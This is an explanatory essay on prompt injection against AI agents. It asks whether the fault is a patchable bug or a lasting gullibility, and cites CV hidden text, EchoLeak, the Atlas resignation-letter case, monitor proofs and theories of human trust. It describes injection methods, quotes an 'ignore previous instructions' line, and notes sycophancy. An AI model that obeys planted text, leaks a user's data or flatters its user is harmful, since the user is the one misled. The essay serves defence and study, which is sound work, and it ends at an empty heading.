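# Should AI systems be treated as gullible, like people, or as software that can be fixed?

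## How text can take over an AI agent, and two ways to describe the fault

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places text in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, an email or a job application, and the text makes the system follow the attacker instead of the user. Ordinary sentences can be enough, so the attacker does not need to steal a password or break into the system. Security agencies and AI companies disagree about what kind of fault this is. Some describe it as a software defect, which engineers can find and remove. Others describe it as closer to gullibility, a tendency to believe or obey a source without enough reason to trust it, which engineers can reduce but not remove. Some use both descriptions in a single document.

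### One sequence of text

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train these models to continue a request with a useful response, so in practice they follow instructions written in plain language. This is the main reason they are useful, but it also means that text can take them over.

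An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act, for example by reading email, browsing the web or making payments. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one model plus the "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. The model itself produces only text. When that text has the form of a request to open a page or send a message, the scaffolding software carries out the request.

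An application builds the model's input by joining pieces of text end to end. The developer's instructions usually come first, followed by the conversation with the user. Whenever the agent fetches a web page or opens an email, the software adds the contents to the same sequence. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls the result "a unified input" and traces the attack to it, because instructions that the developer trusts arrive together with data from strangers.

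*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual scheme for labelling text, in which tags mark each stretch as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Under this scheme, the developer's text outranks the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. But the tags are part of the same sequence as the rest of the text, and they work only to the extent that training has taught the model to give them weight. Ye and colleagues argue that models judge where a passage comes from largely by how it sounds, whatever its tag.

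### The CV with hidden text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) by David C, a technical director there, gives a low-stakes example. A recruiting tool instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, then adds the CV's text below that instruction. One candidate has put a sentence in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The sentence is in white letters on a white page, so a recruiter can't see it, but the tool extracts text of any colour. The model therefore receives one instruction from the employer and another from the applicant, and if it follows the applicant's, it approves the CV for interview.

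Each component did roughly what its makers built it to do. The extractor extracted the text and the model followed an instruction, but the instruction came from the wrong person. Hiring makes this easy to see because, as Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield*, the applicant supplies the material that the assessor reads.

Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found such a line at the bottom of an engineering application by turning all the text in the document black, according to OODA Loop's *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It*. The applicant, a 23-year-old named Tom Oliver, had picked up the idea on TikTok and saw nothing wrong with it. The New York Times' *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that he did not get the job.

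How common this is depends on what one counts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs and flagged hidden text in 2,030 of them, about 1%. More than nine in ten of those held only invisible lists of skills or job terms, a trick that appears in CVs from 2019 and was presumably meant for older keyword-matching software. The paper's percentages imply that about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction to the machine. The researchers did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcome, which Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, attributes to ethical concerns.

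A controlled experiment provides evidence that such an attack can work. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job, all with the same experience, and added one sentence to one CV. When the sentence ordered the model to rate that candidate above all the others, the CV rose in 85% of rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in 60% with GPT-4o-mini. Praise without an order worked just as often on DeepSeek-V3.2, but in only 7% of rounds on GPT-4o-mini, so the attack does not always need a command. The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick and had nearly vanished once about 80% of them did.

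Neither model is among the leading ones of late 2026, and the trick seems less likely to work in real hiring. Recruiters and other experts told The Independent that it now usually fails and may hurt the applicant's chances.

### What prompt injection is not

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user gets a model to break its rules, such as by coaxing a chatbot into giving a recipe for a weapon. By the software developer Simon Willison's (2024) definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* on maxime.sh reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

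In practice, jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in who attacks whom. A jailbreaker is the user and gets what he asked for, while the harm falls on the company that made the model or on the public. In prompt injection, a third party misleads the agent, and the victim is usually the user, who may have asked only for a summary of the morning's email. Usage varies, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, applies the term "direct injection" to an attacker who types straight into the chat window. Rijo keeps "indirect injection" for text planted where a model will later fetch it, which is the kind that threatens agents.

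Ordinary error is different again, because it has no attacker. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) quotes an example from Google's security staff in which a user tells an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike. Confidential information may reach a stranger, just as it might in an attack. A clearer request would probably have prevented this mistake, but an attacker can respond to a clearer request by writing a different email.

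### Why the matter grew

According to Rijo, the security company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that a sentence inside a text the model GPT-3 was asked to translate could make it abandon the translation and write something else. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, and Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted that he didn't know how to prevent it reliably.

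At that stage the consequences were mostly comic. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. A program that can only write text can embarrass its owner or mislead a reader, but it cannot do much else.

That changed when AI systems gained the ability to use tools. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI described an attack that its own automated testing had found against the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on web pages as the user would. The test planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead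 of writing the reply.

Willison describes the most dangerous arrangement as a "lethal trifecta," in which an agent has access to private data, is exposed to text from strangers, and can send information out. An email assistant has all three from the start.

The problem has persisted as models have improved. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, in different ways but through the same flaw. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Agents are also moving into settings where mistakes do more harm. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) noted their growing use in "mission-critical environments" when it announced joint guidance on them with agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

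### Two framings

The terms used to debate what kind of fault this is come from two older fields, computer security and fraud prevention. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use. A patch is a change that removes a known vulnerability from a product already in use. Social engineering means getting access or money by deceiving a person instead of attacking a machine. Phishing is social engineering by message, typically a fake email from a seemingly trustworthy sender, meant to get a password or a payment. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker gets the system to take the harmful action. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place.

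Under the bug framing, prompt injection is a software defect whose cause engineers can find and remove. In the CV case, Barach says, the fault exists whenever any of the applicant's text ends up in the region of the input reserved for the employer's instructions. A design that made this impossible would end the fault, whatever the applicant wrote. Barach tested his design on a simulated screener, so his results show the logic of the idea, not how real models behave. Much of the industry's daily practice fits this framing. Rijo notes that EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which one crafted email could draw data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, received a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and a severity score of 9.3, as any serious bug would. OpenAI, in *Understanding prompt injections*, offers rewards to researchers who find new routes of attack. Willison lists more than a dozen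 products in which researchers had found such holes, and vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave. This protects the user but does not stop the model from following the planted text.

In the susceptibility framing, the fault is a lasting tendency to be misled. Developers can weaken it through training and limit the damage it does, but some attacks will always succeed. The NCSC's David C holds this view because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar position from experience, and compares the most effective attacks to the social engineering of people. Developers who take this view put less effort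 into recognising every malicious sentence and more into limiting what a misled agent can do. The recruiting tool might score CVs but be unable to reject anyone or book an interview. An email agent might have to ask before it sends anything to a new address.

An organisation can hold both views. In its December 2025 account of the resignation letter, OpenAI promises to "discover and patch" attacks before criminals use them, but concedes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The two statements are compatible if the patches stop particular attacks but leave the tendency behind them in place. Four decisions still depend on which view someone takes.

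Whether people treat the fault as a bug or a tendency affects how they test for it. After repairing a bug, a tester can repeat the attack and see whether it still works, but with a tendency the tester has to estimate how often an agent gives way, including to attackers who adapt. A company can hold back a product until a fix is ready, but if no complete fix is coming, it has to decide how much access to give an agent that remains open to attack. A vendor who leaves a removable defect in place seems responsible for the damage, while if the weakness is known and lasting, attention shifts towards whoever connected the agent to the bank account. Research money can go to finding a model that reliably keeps instructions apart from data, or to ways of containing models that don't.

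## What a software bug is, and why prompt injection may not be one

A bug that a vendor can patch has four features. The program does something its specification rules out. Engineers can locate the cause. They can make a change that removes the whole class of fault, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. And they can run a test that shows the fault has not returned after later changes to the code. Many ordinary bugs lack the third feature, because programmers often fix one crash and leave similar ones in place, but security agencies ask for it. Healthcare IT News' *CISA launches Secure by Design Alerts* quotes two CISA officials, Goldstein and Lord, who want manufacturers to find the root cause of recurring defects and then make changes that "eliminate those classes of vulnerability".

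### SQL injection, the model case

Most websites keep their records in a database, and most databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's staff can look up orders by surname. The program takes a half-written command, roughly "find the orders where the surname is", adds whatever the employee typed between quotation marks, and sends the result to the database. This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and tries to process "Brien" as the next part of the command. An attacker can type a quotation mark on purpose and follow it with their own command. David C writes that one harmless-looking field on a web page can let an outsider extract or modify the entire database.

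The first two marks are easy to see here. The specification called for a search by surname, but text entered as a surname could change the search itself. The cause is the line of code that joins the surname to the text of the search.

The fix is a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a gap where the surname belongs, and the database interprets it. The program then sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames on file. Because the database has already interpreted the command, it can't treat anything in the surname as a command. O'Brien gets his orders, and the attacker's text is handled as a surname that matches no orders. The fix has the third mark because it covers every surname anyone could type. It has the fourth because a reviewer can search the code for commands that the program still builds by joining text, which is a better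 test than trying a few hundred attacks.

These fixes have to be applied one program at a time. Malwarebytes dates the first documented SQL injection to 1998 and notes that such attacks still occur. David C says they peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of leaks led to better defaults. Where the flaw remains, a programmer has usually built a query the old way, and the fix is well known.

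### The NCSC's argument

David C's article for the NCSC, published on 8 December 2025, warns web developers against carrying this experience over to language models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In SQL, an instruction is something the database does, and data is something it stores or looks up. A fix therefore has a boundary to enforce.
2. A language model has no such boundary. It takes the text so far and predicts the next token.
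3. Filters, special training and labels for untrusted text lay a distinction over a technology that lacks one, so none of them enforces it.
4. Developers should therefore stop treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

He hedges the third step, saying only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

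The phrase in the fourth step adapts an old term. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, citing a case on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The machine had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let customers name a file for its debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

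Hardy's compiler had both its own permissions and the customer's, and it used its own to open a file that the customer had chosen. The repair, which has all four marks, is to open such files with the customer's permissions, so that the operating system refuses any file the customer isn't allowed to open.

A case from June 2026 looks much like the compiler case. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *June 2026 Archives*, quotes a news report about a hacker who asked Meta's support chatbot to add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account. The chatbot sent a verification code to the new address, the hacker repeated the code back, and the chatbot offered to reset the password. The hacker simply made a request to a program that could change accounts, without planting any text. Instagram said it had fixed the problem. Schneier replied that the company had probably blocked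 this one tactic, and that the many others "cannot be blocked as a class".

He seems right about the chatbot but too pessimistic about protecting the accounts. Nobody knows how to list every way of talking a chatbot into something. But if the account system sends codes only to an address already on file, and the chatbot can't change that, a hacker can't steal an account this way, however persuasive they are.

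An email agent is harder to repair in this way because it reads its user's request and a stranger's email in one sequence, and acts with the user's permissions throughout. The compiler didn't have to infer from a file name who was asking, because the operating system already had that information. David C reports a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This applies the compiler's repair in the software around the model rather than in the model itself.

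### Testing the premises

The first premise is true, but SQL's boundary is easy to enforce because the database only has to compare the letters in a surname, not understand them. An email agent's job is to understand emails and often to act on them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which someone asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not settle whether the approval is real. The agent could ignore all such claims, but it would then ignore the true ones as well.

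To test existing defences on this kind of message, they produced 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differed by one clause, and one of them claimed an authority that the user had never granted. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was close to impossible to pass, though, because the detectors were given the email but not what the user had asked the agent to do. It is useful because it shows how much of the problem lies outside the email. If someone built the boundary that David C finds missing, it would stop hidden commands but do little about lies.

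The second premise is accurate about a model's output but less so about what happens inside it. Ye and colleagues had models read the same web text with only the label changed, for example to "user", "tool" or the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity, where it could learn only the labels' effects. The classifier succeeded, so a model's internal activity does reflect who is supposed to be speaking.

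They then applied the classifier to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With correct labels, it gave passages of the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with the labels removed and 85% when a label assigned the whole conversation to the user, so the style of the text had determined the result. The same kind of confusion predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

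So the distinction exists, but whoever writes the text can imitate it. For security, that is nearly as bad as having no distinction, because a stranger can claim a privilege by adopting the right tone. Schneier and Barath Raghavan write, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, still described an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

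The third premise holds for models built the way today's are. A model can learn to give less weight to text from a tool, but even a strong learned tendency is not a guarantee. Ye and colleagues, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), expect defence to remain a game of whack-a-mole "unless LLMs achieve genuine role perception". Some researchers are trying to build models that do keep instructions apart from data. If one of those designs works, the third premise will fail, and the NCSC's conclusion will apply only to one generation of language models.

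### From the model to the system

The premises concern only the model, so even if they all hold, they don't show that nobody can remove the fault from the larger system that contains the model.

The telephone network had the same problem. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that in the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T changed the tones, made them more complicated and tried to keep them secret, but this class of attack remained possible because callers' voices and the network's control signals used the same channel. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. This worked without any way to tell a whistle from a genuine signal, because the network no longer acted on tones in the voice channel.

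For AI agents, the strongest result of this kind is a proof in Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026). It covers agents that fix their plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. A separate program, the monitor, allows or denies every tool call. Dongol compares each agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn no more about the user's secrets from it than from the twin.

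This standard handles cases that a simpler one gets wrong. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who plants the instruction "send your calendar" has manipulated the model, but he gains nothing, because he could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the agent also follows a planted instruction to send a password reset code, the attacker learns something the twin would never reveal, and the agent fails the standard.

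Suppose Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email, and finds in it an instruction to fetch a web address that contains the number. The plan never called for fetching anything. If the monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email, the call fails even if the model obeys the attacker. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof of a more general result. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and does so no later than the first untrusted read, then no injection adds a leak, even if the model obeys it. The timing matters because an agent that locks its sending tool after reading the email, but before looking up the secret, can still leak whatever was already in its memory.

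The theorem holds only if each injection amounts to a single tool call and the model's choice of when to obey does not depend on the secrets. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of outgoing messages but not their precise timing. The restriction on tools also rules out some tasks, because an agent that loses its sending tool when it reads an email cannot reply to it. A monitor can pass Dongol's test perfectly without being useful, for example by denying every call.

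Two other exclusions matter more. The result does not cover agents in which the model chooses every step as it goes, which is how many agents work, or attacks that make an agent act wrongly without leaking anything. The CV with hidden text from the previous section falls under the second exclusion. The applicant wanted a better score, the score is the tool's whole output, and the employer can't withdraw any permission and still have a working screener. Alice's summary has the same weakness, since the email can't be used to steal her account number but can still make the summary false. A flaw that can't be removed from the model may therefore still be removable from the system if the harm passes through a tool that the task can do without, but it almost certainly isn't if the harm lies in the model's own judgement.

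### Is prevention impossible in general?

Schneier (2026) wrote on 31 July, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", and linked to a paper. A reader objected that the paper was about jailbreaks and didn't prove this. The paper is most likely *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). It fits the reader's description, and NIST, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, had publicised it seven weeks before Schneier wrote. NIST said in its announcement that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system into disregarding its rules.

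Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics, in a later version by Gregory Chaitin. The argument goes like this:

1. A policy forbids some prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with a harmless remark about the weather.
2. Pick a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs are that short, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
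3. Suppose a checker could verify that statement for some prompt. Then one could write a program that searches through all prompts and all proofs, and prints the first prompt that the checker confirms.
4. That search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it has to contain only the number *n*, and writing down even a million takes about 20 bits. So a short program would have printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, and the checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any prompt.

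The proof is a version of Chaitin's, and it shows that no checker can prove every truth about forbidden prompts. The unprovable truths concern how long a program must be to print a prompt, which a guardrail doesn't need to know in order to block it. Nothing in the four steps shows that a prompt gets past the guardrail. The proof would apply equally to a filter that stopped every attack by refusing everything. The conclusion in NIST's announcement therefore needs a further argument. Vassilev argues that language allows endless ways to disguise an intention, while any set of rules is finite. That is plausible, and experience supports it, but it isn't a theorem.

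The reader's objection is partly right, since Vassilev does define security as resistance to jailbreaking. But the mathematics applies to strings of text, which include planted emails as well as typed questions. Jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in what the defender can do. The harm in a jailbreak is usually the model's answer, so the defender has to judge text, whereas the harm in prompt injection is often an action, and the defender can remove the means to perform it.

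Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, get closer to the subject. Their question is how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at its representation inside the model, meaning the numbers into which the model converts it. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

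where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, the best possible judge would still be wrong 1% of the time. From this, from the fact that untrusted text feeds into the computation that decides on tool calls, and from the fact that training covers only finitely many phrasings, they conclude that no defence inside the model can guarantee perfect security.

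The theorem depends heavily on the word "perfect", which here means that two inputs with the same meaning must give exactly the same probabilities of refusing or of calling a tool. A model that resisted an attack 99.9% of the time in one wording and 99.8% in another would fail this standard. The theorem also assumes that the two sets overlap for text the model has processed in context, and the paper cites the success of known attacks as evidence that this is realistic. The theorem doesn't specify how large the overlap must be, and it doesn't apply to systems in which an external mechanism decides on tool calls or to models that process trusted and untrusted text separately.

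*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers another common defence, a wrapper that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. Suppose the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. A prompt on the edge of the safe region has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, and the wrapper leaves all of those unchanged, so it must leave the edge prompt unchanged too. Under a further assumption about how sharply the danger rises beyond the edge, some clearly unsafe prompts also get through. The theorem doesn't cover wrappers that can reject prompts, as many real filters do.

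Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the least formal argument, which may also be the hardest to refute. For any action an agent should sometimes take, an attacker can describe circumstances in which it would be appropriate. If the agent can't check the circumstances, it must either act on some lies or refuse some honest requests. A different architecture wouldn't solve this, and a human clerk with the same email and no telephone would have the same problem. With a telephone, the clerk could call the department head to check, and an agent would also need a way to check the request that doesn't rely on the message.

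None of these results sets a minimum for how often attacks succeed in practice. In the figures Schneier was discussing, attackers who had 15 attempts at Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agents across 129 test scenarios. Preventing every attack can be impossible in general even if attacks rarely succeed in these tests. SQL injection is different because parameterised queries prevent it by design, so their protection doesn't have to be measured as a success rate.

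### The case for calling it a bug anyway

The classic statement of the bug framing is CISA's blog post *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, which MeriTalk dates to 18 August 2023. In it, Lai and Spring dismissed the mysticism around AI and wrote that "AI is a type of software system". They argued that manufacturers should therefore treat their customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life. That October, CISA and 13 other governments extended their secure-by-design principles to makers of AI systems (Axios, *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design*, 2023). In November, CISA and the NCSC issued guidelines for secure AI development, backed by 23 cybersecurity organisations (CISA, 2023).

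These documents predate agents that read email and spend money, and it would be unfair to read them as promising that prompt injection can be patched. OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI* (2023) highlighted the warning that machine learning code is particularly hard and expensive to fix after deployment, which was an argument for getting the design right beforehand. CISA's joint guidance on agents from 2026 also advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. The agency still places responsibility on whoever builds the system, but it no longer writes as though a well-built system could be trusted to behave as expected.

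The history of buffer overflows supports calling prompt injection a bug better than any agency statement does. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold, and an attacker can use the excess to plant instructions that the computer then runs. As with prompt injection, the machine keeps code and data in the same place. Pant and colleagues trace the problem to the 1970s and count roughly three decades of layered defences, including a compiler safeguard in 1998, processor support from 2003, and programming languages that rule the fault out altogether. For most of that time no change removed the whole class of faults, and security staff managed what was left. People still called it a bug rather than concluding that computers were gullible, and their insistence that it had a technical fix probably helped to produce one.

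The comparison is good except on the first mark. A buffer overflow is defined exactly, as a write beyond the end of the buffer, and a machine can check for it at every step without knowing what the program is for. Prompt injection has no such definition, because whether an agent should act on a sentence in an email depends on who wrote it, what the user wanted and sometimes whether the sentence is true. The employer who bought the CV screener could specify that the tool must not let applicants set their own scores. But nobody can specify which sentences the model should follow, except in words that the model would again have to interpret.

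The industry nonetheless treats prompt injection as a bug, with some reason. A CVE number, the kind of catalogue entry EchoLeak received, gives vendors, customers and researchers one name for one flaw. The catalogue's managers argue that a CVE identifies a vulnerability, which Shostack (2026) calls a useful reminder in *Appsec roundup*. The number applies to a particular hole in a particular product, not to the tendency that all language models share, and it does not certify that the vendor can remove the underlying cause. It still sets a severity, gives the vendor a deadline, and lets customers find out whether they have anything to install.

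### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711, shows what such an entry covers. The research team Aim Labs found it and made it public in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers. In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an email whose instructions read like advice to a human reader, which gets it past Microsoft's filter for injected commands. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Microsoft 365 Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the email's instructions, and puts confidential text in the address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser automatically requests the image, which sends the text out through a Microsoft service that the page's security rules allow.

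The attack exploited several weaknesses in sequence, and only some of them had all four marks of a bug. The last ones were ordinary bugs, because a page that displays confidential answers should not send their contents to strangers. Engineers can find the rule that allowed this, block outside images entirely, and check after every update that the block still works. The filter's failure fits the definition less well. Microsoft could train the filter to recognise this email, but not every rewording of it. The model's readiness to follow the email's instructions had none of the marks except, arguably, a known cause.

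Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the flaw and that customers needed to do nothing. In its public notice, it described the flaw as command injection that could disclose information, but did not specify which link in the attack chain it had changed. Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, as Willison's list of fixes documents. If Microsoft did the same, the patch was real and the 9.3 severity score no longer describes the product. But an outsider's email could still reach Copilot and influence its answers. For instance, it could supply the wrong bank details when an employee asks how to pay a supplier, without any data leaving the company.

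Companies' bug bounty terms follow the same division. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot has excluded injections whose results only the attacker sees. When Google opened a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025, its examples of qualifying bugs included planted text that unlocks someone's front door through a smart-home device or sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. It directed complaints about a model's output to the product's feedback button. OpenAI has asked researchers to show a realistic way that users' data could be exposed. In each case, the researcher has to show that the injection could harm someone, not just that the model followed the injected instructions.

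Anthropic had trouble drawing this line the same month. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that planted text could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic first closed the report because it classed the problem as model safety, which was outside its vulnerability programme. Days later it reversed the decision, called the rejection a process mistake, and confirmed that data theft by this route was in scope. The attack had not changed, but the first reviewer had looked at the model following an instruction and the second at the product letting the files out.

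## What gullibility is, and whether language models have it

The main alternative to calling prompt injection a bug is to call language models gullible, meaning that they trust sources without enough reason. Nobody can check everything they hear, so someone who trusts a good source isn't gullible just because it turns out to be wrong. Psychologists disagree about how often people are gullible, and their reasons help to show whether a machine could be.

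### How people decide whom to believe

Dan Sperber and six colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding being misinformed. If listening usually harmed people, they would stop, and speakers would have no reason to speak. Communication survives because listeners can protect themselves. They judge whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the content fits what they already know.

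Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, puts less weight on vigilance. According to his truth-default theory (2014), people normally assume a message is honest without considering that it might not be. They start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. In experiments, people correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Levine still thinks the default is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and a small number of liars tell most of the lies.

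Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. He finds that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns change few minds, and that people who accept a wild rumour seldom act as if it were true. In 2016, a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive. One believer went there with a rifle, but most did nothing or only left the restaurant a bad review.

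All three accounts tie trust to who is speaking and to what the listener already knows. AI agents have trouble even identifying who is speaking. Ye and colleagues found that a stranger who writes in the right style can pass for the user or even for the model's own reasoning. People can be talked into bad decisions, but they don't mistake a letter for their own thoughts. Mercier's reassurance about inaction doesn't apply to AI agents either, because people set them up to act on what they read.

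### Ignorance, obedience and sycophancy

Ignorance is a lack of information. An agent might pay a travel refund because an email falsely claims that the department head approved it. The agent is ignorant if it had no way to ask him, but gullible if it could have asked and didn't.

Obedience means doing what someone orders, whether or not one believes them. A soldier can obey an order he thinks is foolish. Developers train models to obey, and a model that carries out its user's request is working properly. The fault is obeying a stranger as if they were the user. A model that follows the hidden line in the CV has this fault, because an order to approve the candidate makes no claim that anyone could believe or doubt.

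Sycophancy is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic model praises its user's bad business plan even though nobody has deceived it. A gullible agent does something that serves a third party at the user's expense. The same model can have both faults, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

For practical purposes, a system is gullible if an untrustworthy source can change what it does even when the system could have recognized that it shouldn't rely on that source. We can test for this without deciding whether a model really believes anything.

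### From Willison's assistant to OpenAI's customer service desk

Simon Willison was already calling models gullible in October 2023, well before OpenAI compared them to people. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) describes an image by Riley Goodside that looked like a blank white square but contained off-white text. When Goodside asked the model what the image said, it followed the instructions in the text, replying that it didn't know and mentioning a sale at Sephora. Willison concluded that models are gullible and that "we need them to stay gullible", because they are useful only if they follow instructions.

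By December 2023, Willison saw gullibility as a problem wider than one class of attack. In *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, Willison (2023) wrote that a human assistant who believed everyone would be of little use, and he blamed gullibility for the shortage of working AI agents. He suspected that nobody could fully solve it without artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. Companies have since released agents to the public without a full solution.

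On 11 March 2026, OpenAI used the comparison with people to make a security argument. It said that, in its experience, the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example was a polite work email about a restructuring that listed a few chores, one of which would have sent an employee's name and address to an outside system. The attack, which outside researchers had reported in 2025, worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI argued that a filter trying to recognise such an email faces the same problem as a person trying to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

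OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to lie, so other systems flag suspicious messages and cap refunds to keep the loss from a successful lie small.

The evidence for the trend is OpenAI's own experience and one worked example, without counts. The remedy also doesn't depend on AI systems being like people, since a cap on refunds would limit the damage from an ordinary software bug just as well. The comparison with people adds the prediction that no filter will ever recognise every attack, because no employer has found a way to recognise every lie.

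OpenAI, however, thinks the weakness can be reduced. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human worker would. In its December 2025 post, OpenAI writes both of patches and of scams that will never be fully "solved". Its goal is for users to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", someone who can still be fooled, but not often.

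### Persuasion techniques tried on models

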